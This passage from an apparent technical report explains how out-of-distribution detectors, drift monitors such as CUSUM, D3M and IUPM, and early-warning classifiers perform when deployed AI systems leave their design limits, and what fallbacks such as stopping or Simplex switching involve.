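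### How well the scores work

One of the two measures researchers usually report is the AUROC, introduced earlier for the sepsis model. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input.

The other measure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at a threshold that correctly identifies 95 per cent of the positives. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues count normal inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when it lets 95 per cent of normal inputs through. The table below calls this the miss rate. Random scores would have a miss rate of 95 per cent. If OOD inputs are counted as the positives instead, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95 per cent of them.

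Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories, and tested it on six other collections. These are four of them, with the average over all six:

| OOD pictures | Miss rate, highest probability (per cent) | Miss rate, energy (per cent) | AUROC, highest probability | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped scenes (LSUN) | 30.8 | 8.3 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
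| Places | 59.5 | 40.1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| House numbers | 48.5 | 35.6 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Textures | 59.3 | 52.8 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Average of six | 51.0 | 33.0 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Even the better score, with an AUROC above 0.9, missed a third of the pictures at a threshold that a developer might choose, although most of the pictures look nothing like the training data. The two measures can also rank the scores differently. On textures, the energy score missed fewer pictures at the chosen threshold but had the lower AUROC.

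Inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on newspaper text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Its highest label probability separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC was only 0.61 for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. Li and colleagues tested 14 newer networks on ImageNet and found that scores based on logits or probabilities had an average miss rate of over 60 per cent.

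No score is best in every case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared three scores on three networks, and each score had the lowest miss rate on a different network. According to Li and colleagues, using the highest probability as the score still tends to be among the best methods, nine years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline.

### Why most alarms can be false

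Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is out-of-distribution (OOD), and a detector flags 95 per cent of OOD inputs but also 5 per cent of normal ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 99,900 are normal. The detector flags 95 of the OOD inputs and 4,995 of the normal ones, so only 95 of its 5,090 flags, or about 2 per cent, are correct.

That detector is much better than the ones tested on ImageNet. A detector with a miss rate of 60 per cent would raise 40 correct alarms and still raise 4,995 false ones, or about 125 false alarms for every correct one. A person who had to check them all would probably soon stop looking carefully. If a detector caught 95 per cent of the inputs outside the training data, it could flag no more than about one normal input in 1,050 for half its alarms to be correct.

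The AUROC hides this problem because it compares one normal input with one OOD input, however rare OOD inputs are in use. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds. In their test with tweets, where 7.7 per cent of the examples were OOD, this area was 41 per cent, although the AUROC was 0.80.

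The same detector becomes more useful as the system moves further outside its design limits. If 1 input in 10 is OOD, 68 per cent of its alarms are correct. The share of inputs that trigger an alarm also rises from about 5 to 14 per cent, so a change in the number of alarms can indicate a change in the share of OOD inputs, even when a single alarm is weak evidence that an input is OOD.

### What normal examples cannot teach

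Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can learn from normal data alone to detect OOD inputs in general, without assumptions about which inputs may appear. Learning here means that the detector's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of training examples grows.

The easiest case to follow is one where normal and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose every input is a single number, with normal inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2 and OOD inputs spread evenly between 1 and 3. An input between 1 and 2 could be either. If 10 per cent of inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything in that range and makes an error 5 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent are OOD, the best rule rejects everything in that range and also errs 5 per cent of the time, while accepting it would raise the error rate to 45 per cent. The training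 examples are all normal, so they look the same in both situations, and the algorithm can't tell from them which rule to use, however many it has.

A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves a similar result for the AUROC, which does not depend on the share of OOD inputs. If several kinds of OOD input are possible, a single ranking of inputs would have to be the best for every kind. When normal and OOD inputs overlap, such a ranking may not exist.

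Detection can be impossible to learn even if normal and OOD inputs never overlap. A training set contains a limited number of examples, and OOD inputs might lie in the gaps between them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain impossible to learn even with no fixed limit on how many examples the algorithm uses before it stops.

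They also showed which assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that every OOD input is more than some distance τ from every normal one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example without accepting any OOD inputs, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all normal inputs. This detector uses the nearest-example score with k = 1 and a threshold set by τ, so the theorem gives some justification for that score. But a developer has to know τ, and inputs as complicated as photographs may require a very large number of examples.

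These proofs concern guarantees that cover every possible kind of OOD input, so they do not imply that detectors usually fail. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for pictures whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data there happen to have properties that make detection easier. If so, a good benchmark result is evidence of how a detector will handle OOD inputs like those in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle the inputs it receives in use.

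### A different question from the one asked

Li and colleagues make the more practical objection that users want to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but a score based on probabilities measures the classifier's uncertainty among its own categories, and a score based on features measures how unusual the input's features are. Either score can give the wrong answer even if the classifier works perfectly.

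In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 per cent accuracy and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from pictures of the three original classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell a cat from a truck without the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so this one had not learned them, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

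A classifier can also be unsure about normal inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, any of which might be the right answer, so the classifier divides its probability among them. Scores based on probabilities separated these photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. OOD pictures of striped textures also scored no differently from normal photographs.

Even where the network has learned the relevant features, it may be unclear which ones a detector should use. When Li and colleagues used the OOD pictures to choose the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so a developer could not have chosen them in advance.

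Making networks larger reduces the problem slowly. To estimate the best that any score based on a network's features could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate normal from OOD pictures using those features. With the largest network they tested, trained on pictures from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was still below 0.95 on OOD pictures that resembled normal ones. They call the gap from a perfect score of 1 irreducible, which is too strong. Their classifier could only draw a straight boundary, and a more flexible one might have separated more of the pictures.

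Modelling the normal data directly seems a more principled approach, since a program could then flag any input that is improbable under the model. But an input is probably OOD if it is much more common among OOD inputs than among normal ones, and that depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | normal)

The best test for an OOD input divides its probability density under the OOD data by its density under the normal data, and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal data flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A rule that flags only large values gives 0.92, because OOD inputs tend to lie on the high side. The perfect model does worse because it also flags very low values, which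 are nearly always normal.

Including examples of OOD inputs in the detector's training partly answers the objection. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, in the ideal case, a network trained this way with the energy score is equivalent to a classifier trained to separate normal inputs from those examples. That is close to the detector's actual task. When Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with examples from a very large collection of other pictures, the average miss rate fell from 33 to 3.3 per cent.

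It is still difficult to choose examples that resemble what will turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third category, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third category, but it couldn't reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. This method is therefore better suited to a factory where staff know which foreign objects tend to end up on the conveyor belt than to a car that may meet almost anything.

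### Unfamiliar inputs that a model can handle

Lohn points out that even an accurate OOD detector would indicate little about how the model will perform on the inputs it flags. In Lohn's tests, accuracy often fell gradually on distorted pictures. A classifier may read a snow-covered stop sign correctly, and rejecting that input as OOD would discard a correct answer.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with performing well on them. Developers often want a model to work on scans from another hospital, and they design networks so that small changes in a picture make little difference to the output. This leaves a detector that relies on the output with less information. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be unsure about out-of-distribution examples lowered its accuracy by more than 10 per cent on pictures that showed the usual categories in an unfamiliar form.

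One answer to Lohn is to predict errors instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as separate problems and found that the classifier's highest probability was useful for both. It separated correct answers from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on a similar collection with 100 categories. But these were mistakes on normal test pictures, so the result does not show that the same score would predict mistakes on unfamiliar ones, where a classifier can be confidently wrong.

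An alarm is more useful when the system has other sensors to rely on. Lohn gives the example of a camera system that flags its own output as unreliable and leaves the decision to radar or to lidar, which measures distances with laser light. He says the value of this handover depends on how often it happens and how independent the sensors are. He also notes that some systems have no safe way to stop relying on a doubtful input. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, and it has to decide whether to swerve, regardless of what the detector reports.

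A second sensor can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a car raises an alarm only if a camera detector and a radar detector both flag the scene, and each detector, as in the earlier example, catches 95 per cent of OOD scenes and falsely flags 5 per cent of normal ones. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 90 per cent of OOD scenes but falsely flags only 0.25 per cent of normal ones. With 1 scene in 1,000 OOD, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 2 to about 27 per cent. The gain is smaller if a common cause, such as spray from a lorry, causes errors in both detectors.

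Some departures from the design envelope can be detected without a learned detector. A clock can show that it is night, a satellite receiver can show that the car has left its approved area, and a rain sensor can show that the road is wet. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, accept that simple sensor checks work well for physical limits such as a temperature range. The base-rate problem also affects these checks much less. If a location check catches every departure and wrongly flags one normal input in 100,000, about 99 per cent of its alarms are correct even when only 1 input in 1,000 is outside the area.

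Ryan and McDermid object that people write such limits according to what people find difficult. Fog and rain are hard for human drivers, but a network's errors may have other causes. The tests of distorted pictures described earlier support this, since mild glass blur did far more harm than severe darkening. Ryan and McDermid give the example of a mural on a building that an object-recognition program labelled as a bus. The scene could have met every condition on a written list of weather, light and location. They propose probing a trained network to find out where it works, and then building monitors for the conditions where it doesn't, but are unsure how feasible this is. Until someone shows that it is feasible, a car needs both explicit checks and learned detectors, because they cover different risks.

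### Large language models

It is often impossible to tell whether a language model's input is OOD in the strict sense, because the training data may include much of the public internet and most developers don't disclose exactly what they used. A company that uses a model through its provider can't search the training text for similar requests. It usually can't access the model's internal features either, so it can't use the Mahalanobis distance or the nearest-example score in their usual forms.

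The highest probability that a language model gives to any next word can be low even when the question is familiar, because the same answer can begin in several ways. If a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris but is equally likely to start with "Paris" or "The", neither word gets more than 50 per cent.

Scores of this kind can fail on text even when the output is a single label. Li and colleagues trained BART, an older and much smaller language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested it on sentence pairs from two other collections. The miss rates were above 95 per cent for the first and 92 per cent for the second, about what random scores would produce. The first collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have been right to be confident on many of its pairs. The result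 is therefore weaker evidence of danger than of the difficulty Lohn describes, which is that a model can be right about an unfamiliar input.

"Out of distribution" can still have a practical meaning for a large language model if it refers to something an outsider can observe. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 described earlier measures how performance changes with the date of an event, the length of a task or the share of errors in the model's history, without settling whether the training data contained anything similar. The results are averages over many inputs, so they don't provide a warning for a particular request. Dates come closest to providing one, because software can flag a question that mentions an event after the model's training data end.

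A company can also compare new requests with those it used to test the product. Suppose an insurer has tested a model on 5,000 questions about household claims. It can use a separate, openly available model to turn each question into a list of features, store the lists, and flag any new question whose list is far from all of them. A question about a ship's cargo would trigger an alarm, even if the language model had been trained on thousands of pages about marine insurance and could answer it well. The alarm would mean that the insurer has no evidence about how the model handles such questions, and the insurer needs to know this to keep the product inside its design envelope.

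## Detecting slow decline before it becomes failure

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model is getting worse, because even a good model makes some mistakes. To detect a decline, an operator has to compare the model's performance on many recent cases with its normal performance. This is fairly easy if the correct answers arrive soon after the model's predictions, and much harder if they arrive late or never.

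### Adding up small excesses

Suppose a model normally errs on 5 per cent of cases and the rate rises to 8 per cent. An alarm set at a daily error rate of 15 per cent might never sound, however long the problem lasted. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule from industrial quality control that adds up small excesses. Each day it updates a running total S:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + today's error rate − normal rate − allowance)

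The allowance is the excess the operator will tolerate. If it is 1 point, a day at 8 per cent adds 8 − 5 − 1 = 2 points to the total. An alarm set at 10 points sounds after 5 such days. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good days can't hide a later decline.

If the correct answers take 30 days to arrive, an alarm that would have sounded after 5 days sounds after 35. At 1,000 cases a day, the model makes 1,050 extra errors by then instead of 150.

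A delay does more harm when the decline continues. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, CUSUM triggers an alarm on day 24 if answers arrive promptly, when the rate is 7.4 per cent. If answers arrive 30 days late, the alarm comes on day 54, when the rate has reached 10.4 per cent.

The rule also needs enough cases each day to avoid false alarms. With 100 cases a day, chance moves the daily error rate by about 2 points in either direction, and the total would reach 10 perhaps once or twice a year even if nothing was wrong. With 1,000 cases a day, false alarms would almost never happen.

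The normal rate has to stay fixed as well. If a team reset it each month to the previous month's rate, a model that lost half a point a month would never set off the alarm. NASA moved its standard in the same way when it reviewed the shuttle's seals.

Correct answers often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions fraud that a bank confirms only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and loans that default months after the lending decision. The answers that arrive first may also be a biased sample. A bank learns the outcome of a loan that defaults after three months long before that of a loan repaid over five years, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

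Some operators want to catch a problem before anybody acts on the predictions. At that stage there are no correct answers to compare the predictions with, so calculating accuracy is often impossible, as Mougan Navarro (2025) explains in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*.

### Why a change in the inputs is a weak alarm

Many operators monitor a system's inputs rather than its performance, although Leest and colleagues note that such measures correlate only weakly with loss of performance. One reason is that a statistical test on a large service detects changes too small to matter. Suppose a service has a million users a day, whose ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. If their average age rises by a tenth of a year, the change is nearly five times the standard error, so a test will flag it even though few models would perform noticeably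 worse.

The same change in the recorded data can also have different causes. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, they really are more likely to leave. But if the software fails to match some users with their listening records and fills in zeros, those users only look inactive. The inputs shift in the same direction in both cases, but the company might need to retrain the model in the first and needs to repair the software in the second.

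Monitoring inputs works better when their volume is the danger, as with Waymo's new alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights. Mougan Navarro proposes comparing how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, so that changes in inputs the model ignores don't trigger an alarm. A change in these contributions shows that the model is behaving differently, but not that it is making more mistakes.

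### Disagreement between models

Two classifiers can do equally well on the training data but disagree on other data, as the one that relied on snow and the one that relied on shape would in summer. More disagreement on new inputs suggests that the training data do not determine the right answers for those inputs. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm based on this idea, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

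The developer first trains a classifier whose last layer outputs a range of possible logits for each input instead of single values. The model's ordinary prediction is the average of the resulting probabilities, and random draws from the range give alternative predictions.

The developer then takes a batch of normal inputs that the classifier did not train on and draws many alternative sets of predictions for it. Each set disagrees with the classifier's ordinary predictions on some share of the batch, and the developer records the largest share. Repeating this for many batches shows how large that figure normally gets. In use, D3M does the same calculation on a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90 per cent of the figures recorded for normal batches.

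If the maximum disagreement was below 12 per cent in nine out of ten normal batches, a new batch with 20 per cent disagreement would set off the alarm. About one normal batch in ten would also set it off, so a hospital that tested one batch a day would get a false alarm roughly every ten days.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table compares D3M with two other methods. Detectron also measures disagreement, but it needs the original training data and has to adjust a model during monitoring. The classifier test trains a program to tell old inputs from new ones, so it responds to any shift, whether or not the shift reduces accuracy.

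| Data | Inputs per batch | D3M (per cent detected) | Detectron | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38 | 24 | 15 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 25 | 57 | 51 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69 | 82 | 98 |
| New CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| New CIFAR-10 | 20 | 45 | 54 | 4 |
| New CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74 | 83 | 4 |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 89 | 97 | 11 |
| Tissue slides | 20 | 93 | 100 | 59 |
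| Tissue slides | 50 | 99 | 96 | 59 |

Detectron did better than D3M in six of the nine comparisons, and D3M's results were erratic. On the heart-disease data, D3M detected decline less often with 20 inputs than with 10, and its detection rate at 20 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across ten repetitions. D3M's advantage is that a hospital can run it without keeping the training patients' records at hand.

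The most useful test used records from general internal medicine wards, where a model predicted which patients would die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to each half-year afterwards. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while the rival methods raised more. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that range. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the change. D3M's advantage in this hospital test was therefore mainly that it raised fewer false alarms.

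D3M can fail in three ways:

- **The correct answers change but the inputs do not.** The proofs behind D3M assume that this never happens. In the earlier example of loan defaults in a recession, the alternative predictions may agree as much as before, and no alarm sounds.
- **The models already disagree on normal data.** If the maximum disagreement is no larger on the new data than on the old, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the chance of detecting a harmful shift is of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects. A more accurate original model makes this less likely.
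- **The model is right and the alternatives are wrong.** If the hospital uses the equivalent of the shape classifier, alternatives that rely on snow will disagree with it in summer and may set off an alarm, though its accuracy has not changed.

### Following a gradual shift

D3M raises an alarm but doesn't estimate accuracy. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes IUPM, a method that estimates accuracy by tracing new inputs back to old ones with known answers.

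IUPM starts with a batch of labelled cases. When the next batch arrives, it uses optimal transport to link the new inputs to the old ones, making the total distance between linked inputs as small as possible. It links each later batch to the one before it in the same way. The links from a new input lead back to one or more of the original cases, and IUPM uses their labels to estimate the right answer. It then compares these estimates with the model's predictions to estimate the model's accuracy.

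The small steps are essential. If two groups of points sit at opposite ends of a bar that turns 2 degrees a day, each group will be where the other began after 90 days. Linking the points directly to their starting positions would mislabel them all, but linking them day by day would label them correctly.

In a similar experiment, Koebler and colleagues rotated two crescent-shaped groups of points by 2 degrees at a time for 100 steps. IUPM's estimates of a small neural network's accuracy were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 23 for direct linking and 35 for estimates based on the network's own confidence. On another artificial dataset, however, IUPM was wrong by 30 points.

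IUPM can also use new labels from people when its estimates become too uncertain. If the original cases linked to a new input have conflicting labels, the estimate is uncertain. When the average uncertainty passes a set limit, people label the most uncertain inputs. This reduced the error on the crescents to about 2 points. There were ten rounds of labelling, each covering half of that step's batch, so people labelled about 5 per cent of all the inputs. Choosing inputs at random gave similar accuracy but needed 23 rounds.

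IUPM's advantage was smaller on distorted photographs. Without extra labels, its average error was 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 for a rival method that counts how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold. The rival method did better when the researchers rotated the photographs.

Koebler and colleagues also tested IUPM on a real change that took place over decades. They trained a network on American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 to classify students as male or female, then ran it on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Its accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then dropped severely, and had partly recovered by 1996. Hairstyles are a likely cause of the drop, since male students around 1980 often wore their hair much as women had around 1930. IUPM was the only method tested that tracked the drop in accuracy.

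This is a clear example of a frozen model that works for thirty years and then gets much worse. The network had no feedback loop, and its recovery shows that no damage had built up inside it. It made more mistakes as the portraits changed, and fewer when they partly changed back. But men's hairstyles may have changed faster after 1966 than before, so the drop does not prove that a steady change in the inputs caused a sudden loss.

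IUPM assumes that each step is small and that similar inputs in consecutive batches have similar correct answers. An overnight hospital merger breaks the first assumption, and the recession breaks the second. Even when both hold, the largest possible error grows with every step. If each week can add half a point of error, the estimate could be 26 points off after a year.

Optimal transport gives every old case equal weight when linking old cases to new ones, so the estimated share of each class stays the same until people supply new labels. If 7 per cent of the original patients had sepsis, IUPM's estimate will stay at 7 per cent, even during an outbreak.

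### Reproducing the change on old data

Leest and colleagues show how much this matters in a streaming example, where they estimated a model's F1 score with two methods. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's alarms that are correct with the share of leavers it catches. One method was a one-step version of optimal transport, and the other was reweighting, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The table shows each method's average error.

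| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software lost listening records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption about the cause was right. When that assumption was wrong, or when both changes happened together, the operator would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

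Counterfactual model testing, which Leest and colleagues propose, treats data faults and changes in the mix of customers as separate causes of decline. The operator starts with old cases whose correct answers are known and alters them to resemble current ones. If system logs show that age is now missing from 60 per cent of records, the operator deletes it from 60 per cent of the old records and fills the gaps as the live software does. The operator then reweights the old cases to match the present mix of customers, using only data that the fault has not affected. Running the model on these altered cases gives an estimate of its current performance. A second run with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would help.

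Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate for Dutch customers and 70 per cent for German ones, and the German share rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Overall accuracy falls from 86 to 82 per cent. If missing ages then lower accuracy by 1 point for Dutch customers and 5 for German ones, overall accuracy falls to 79.4 per cent. Fixing the missing ages would raise it by 2.6 points, but a test on the old mix of customers would have shown a gain of only 1.8.

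Leest and colleagues tested the combined method on twelve public datasets and on data about subscriptions, taxi journeys and loans, adding simulated faults. When data were missing, their estimate of accuracy on the subscription data was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best, but assuming no change gave a slightly more accurate estimate of the F1 score on loans with missing data.

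They also followed the subscription model through twelve weeks that included five faults. Each correct answer took 37 days to arrive. The most conspicuous fault came in week 6, when the software failed to find many users' profiles, but repairing it would have gained little. The most valuable repair was to a table of payment types.

But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and the share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish why. The correct answers for that week would have arrived in weeks 13 and 14, so CUSUM would also have been too late to help.

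The method depends on logs that record each fault and old cases that cover the kinds of customers the company has now. It also assumes that customers who look alike in the unaffected data still behave as they used to. The researchers found that the estimates got worse when some faults went unnoticed, but they didn't test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault.

D3M, IUPM and counterfactual testing all miss a change in the correct answers when the inputs stay the same. An operator therefore still needs some correct answers, for example from experts who check a random sample. If they check 200 cases a month and the error rate is 5 per cent, the standard error of each monthly estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, so a rise to 8 per cent would usually become clear within a few months.

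### Whether a collapse can be forecast

All these methods measure present performance. A forecast would have to detect that a system is close to collapse while it still works well.

In the fold equation described earlier, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state gets closer to disappearing. This effect is called critical slowing down. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews its use to warn of abrupt changes in ecosystems, the climate and other complex systems.

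An observer need not disturb the system on purpose, because random disturbances leave a trace in ordinary records. Suppose x is the system's distance from its stable state, and a fraction a of that distance remains after each time step:

x at the next step = a · x now + a random disturbance

The correlation between one reading and the next, called the autocorrelation, is then a. If the disturbances have variance σ², the variance of x is σ² / (1 − a²).

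| Autocorrelation a | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance of x (multiples of σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

As recovery slows, successive readings become more alike and the system wanders further from its stable state. An operator could look for both changes without knowing where the tipping point is.

The warning appears only if the system has a stable state that weakens gradually. Nothing pulled the Patriot's clock error back towards zero, so there was no recovery to slow down. As far as anyone knows, the Wuhan taxis gave no warning either, because the order or lost connection that stopped them came from outside.

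Rising variance and slow recovery can both be false alarms. Variance also rises when the disturbances themselves get larger, as when a robot moves from smooth floors to rough ones. A remote-assistance queue near capacity takes much longer to clear a backlog, but it may run near capacity for months without collapsing.

Estimating autocorrelation also requires many readings. With 50 daily readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.1, so a system that reaches its tipping point within a few weeks may produce too little data for a reliable warning.

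No one seems to have published a demonstration of critical slowing down before failure in a deployed AI system. The language-model agents that ran simulated vending businesses would be reasonable candidates for a test, since some got stuck after small mistakes. Researchers could introduce harmless errors at regular intervals and measure whether the agents take longer to recover in the runs that later break down.

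### Warning signals in a robot model

Another approach is to train a program on recorded runs to recognise signs of failure. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tried this with OpenVLA, an openly available model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They ran it 20 times on each of five simulated tasks. It succeeded in 57 per cent of runs with normal images, but in only 17 per cent when a black patch covered about 12 per cent of each image.

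The researchers recorded the numbers inside three of the model's layers at every step. They trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether the robot would fail soon, and tested it on failures within the next 15 steps. They compared it with two simpler measures. One was how far the numbers lay along the direction that separates the average failed run from the average successful one. The other was how much the model's chosen movements varied when the researchers slightly shifted the camera image several times.

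In the table, the precision-recall area again roughly measures the share of alarms that are correct, and lead time is the number of steps between the first warning and the recorded failure. The last two columns come from separate runs in which each warning made the robot briefly substitute a dummy action.

| Measure | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Lead time (steps) | Warnings per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
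| Classifier, layer 8 | 0.952 | 0.229 | 164 | 6.5 |
| Classifier, layer 10 | 0.801 | 0.092 | 335 | 3.3 |
| Classifier, layer 16 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 182 | 10.0 |
| Average difference, layer 16 | 0.654 | 0.057 | 375 | 6.5 |
| Variation in movements | 0.496 | – | – | – |

The best classifier separated steps near failure from other steps very well, while variation in movements separated them no better than chance. But few steps are close to a failure, and the classifier's precision-recall area of 0.352 suggests that many of its alarms would still be wrong.

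The long lead times are weak evidence that the warnings were useful, because an alarm that sounded at the start of every run would have the longest lead time. The weaker measures gave the earliest warnings. The best classifier's first warning came 182 steps before failure on average, although its training labels covered only the last 20 steps. With ten warnings per run, an operator could not tell which one to act on.

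On normal images, the same classifier gave 3.32 warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since 43 per cent of normal runs failed, but its AUROC in the runs with warnings was only 0.673. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC was about 0.7.

Even the score of 0.972 may be too high. The training and test runs shared the same tasks, object layouts and starting positions, so the classifier could have learned features of particular runs. Automatic rules set the failure times, and a run that met none of the rules counted as failing when its time ran out. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that a classifier could predict such a failure partly by recognising how far the run has progressed. They conclude that the model's internal numbers contain information about failure, but that a usable warning system would need tests with new starting positions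 and separately chosen thresholds. They did not measure whether the robot recovered more slowly before it failed, so their results are not evidence of critical slowing down.

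## What a system can do once it is outside its limits

An alarm helps only if the system can then do something safer than carrying on. It can stop, switch to a simpler controller, continue with less speed or fewer functions, decline a doubtful case, or hand over to a person. Each response depends on something still working, and whatever set off the alarm may have disabled that too.

### Stopping

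SAE International uses the term minimal risk condition for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when its trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 car, which drives without a person ready to take over, has to reach this state by itself. Depending on what has failed, it may stop in its lane or drive to the side of the road.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a failed train that stops as an example of a safe failure. Railway signals keep other trains away from it, but a stopped car has no such protection. Suppose the car is just beyond a bend, and a driver approaching at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) first sees it from 100 metres away. If the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes 135 metres, so the driver hits the car at about 20 metres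 per second.

Pulling over can also go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Clearing the lane is usually sensible, but the software had not detected that she was under the car. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations.

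Some systems have no safe state they can reach. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity could not safely shut down in mid-air, and it most needed a good velocity estimate when it landed. A software agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither, unless its developers have made the move all-or-nothing.

### Switching to a simpler controller

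The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller may be a neural network that drives well but that nobody can fully analyse. Many times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
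2. The switching logic predicts the state the system would be in one cycle later.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If so, the system carries out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over.

When the system is in state x, a proposed command u passes only if the state one cycle later, f(x, u), is in R, the set of states from which the simple controller can recover.

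A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. The simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop the car. The car moves 2 metres in each control cycle of a tenth of a second. At 42.5 metres from the lorry, the complex controller's command is to keep going. That would leave 40.5 metres, which is enough to stop, so the switching logic allows it. One cycle later, the same command would leave 38.5 metres, so the switching logic hands control to the simple controller, which brakes and stops the car half a metre short of the lorry. If the switching logic had waited until the car was visibly in danger, it would have switched too late to prevent a collision.

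Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the switching logic and the set R, but they don't have to prove anything about the neural network, which is why this approach appeals to Bloomfield and Rushby. They argue that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, and that nobody yet understands the inner workings of learned components well enough to supply the missing evidence. They therefore propose surrounding these components with simpler guards, so that the whole system can be trustworthy even if engineers assume very little about the AI.

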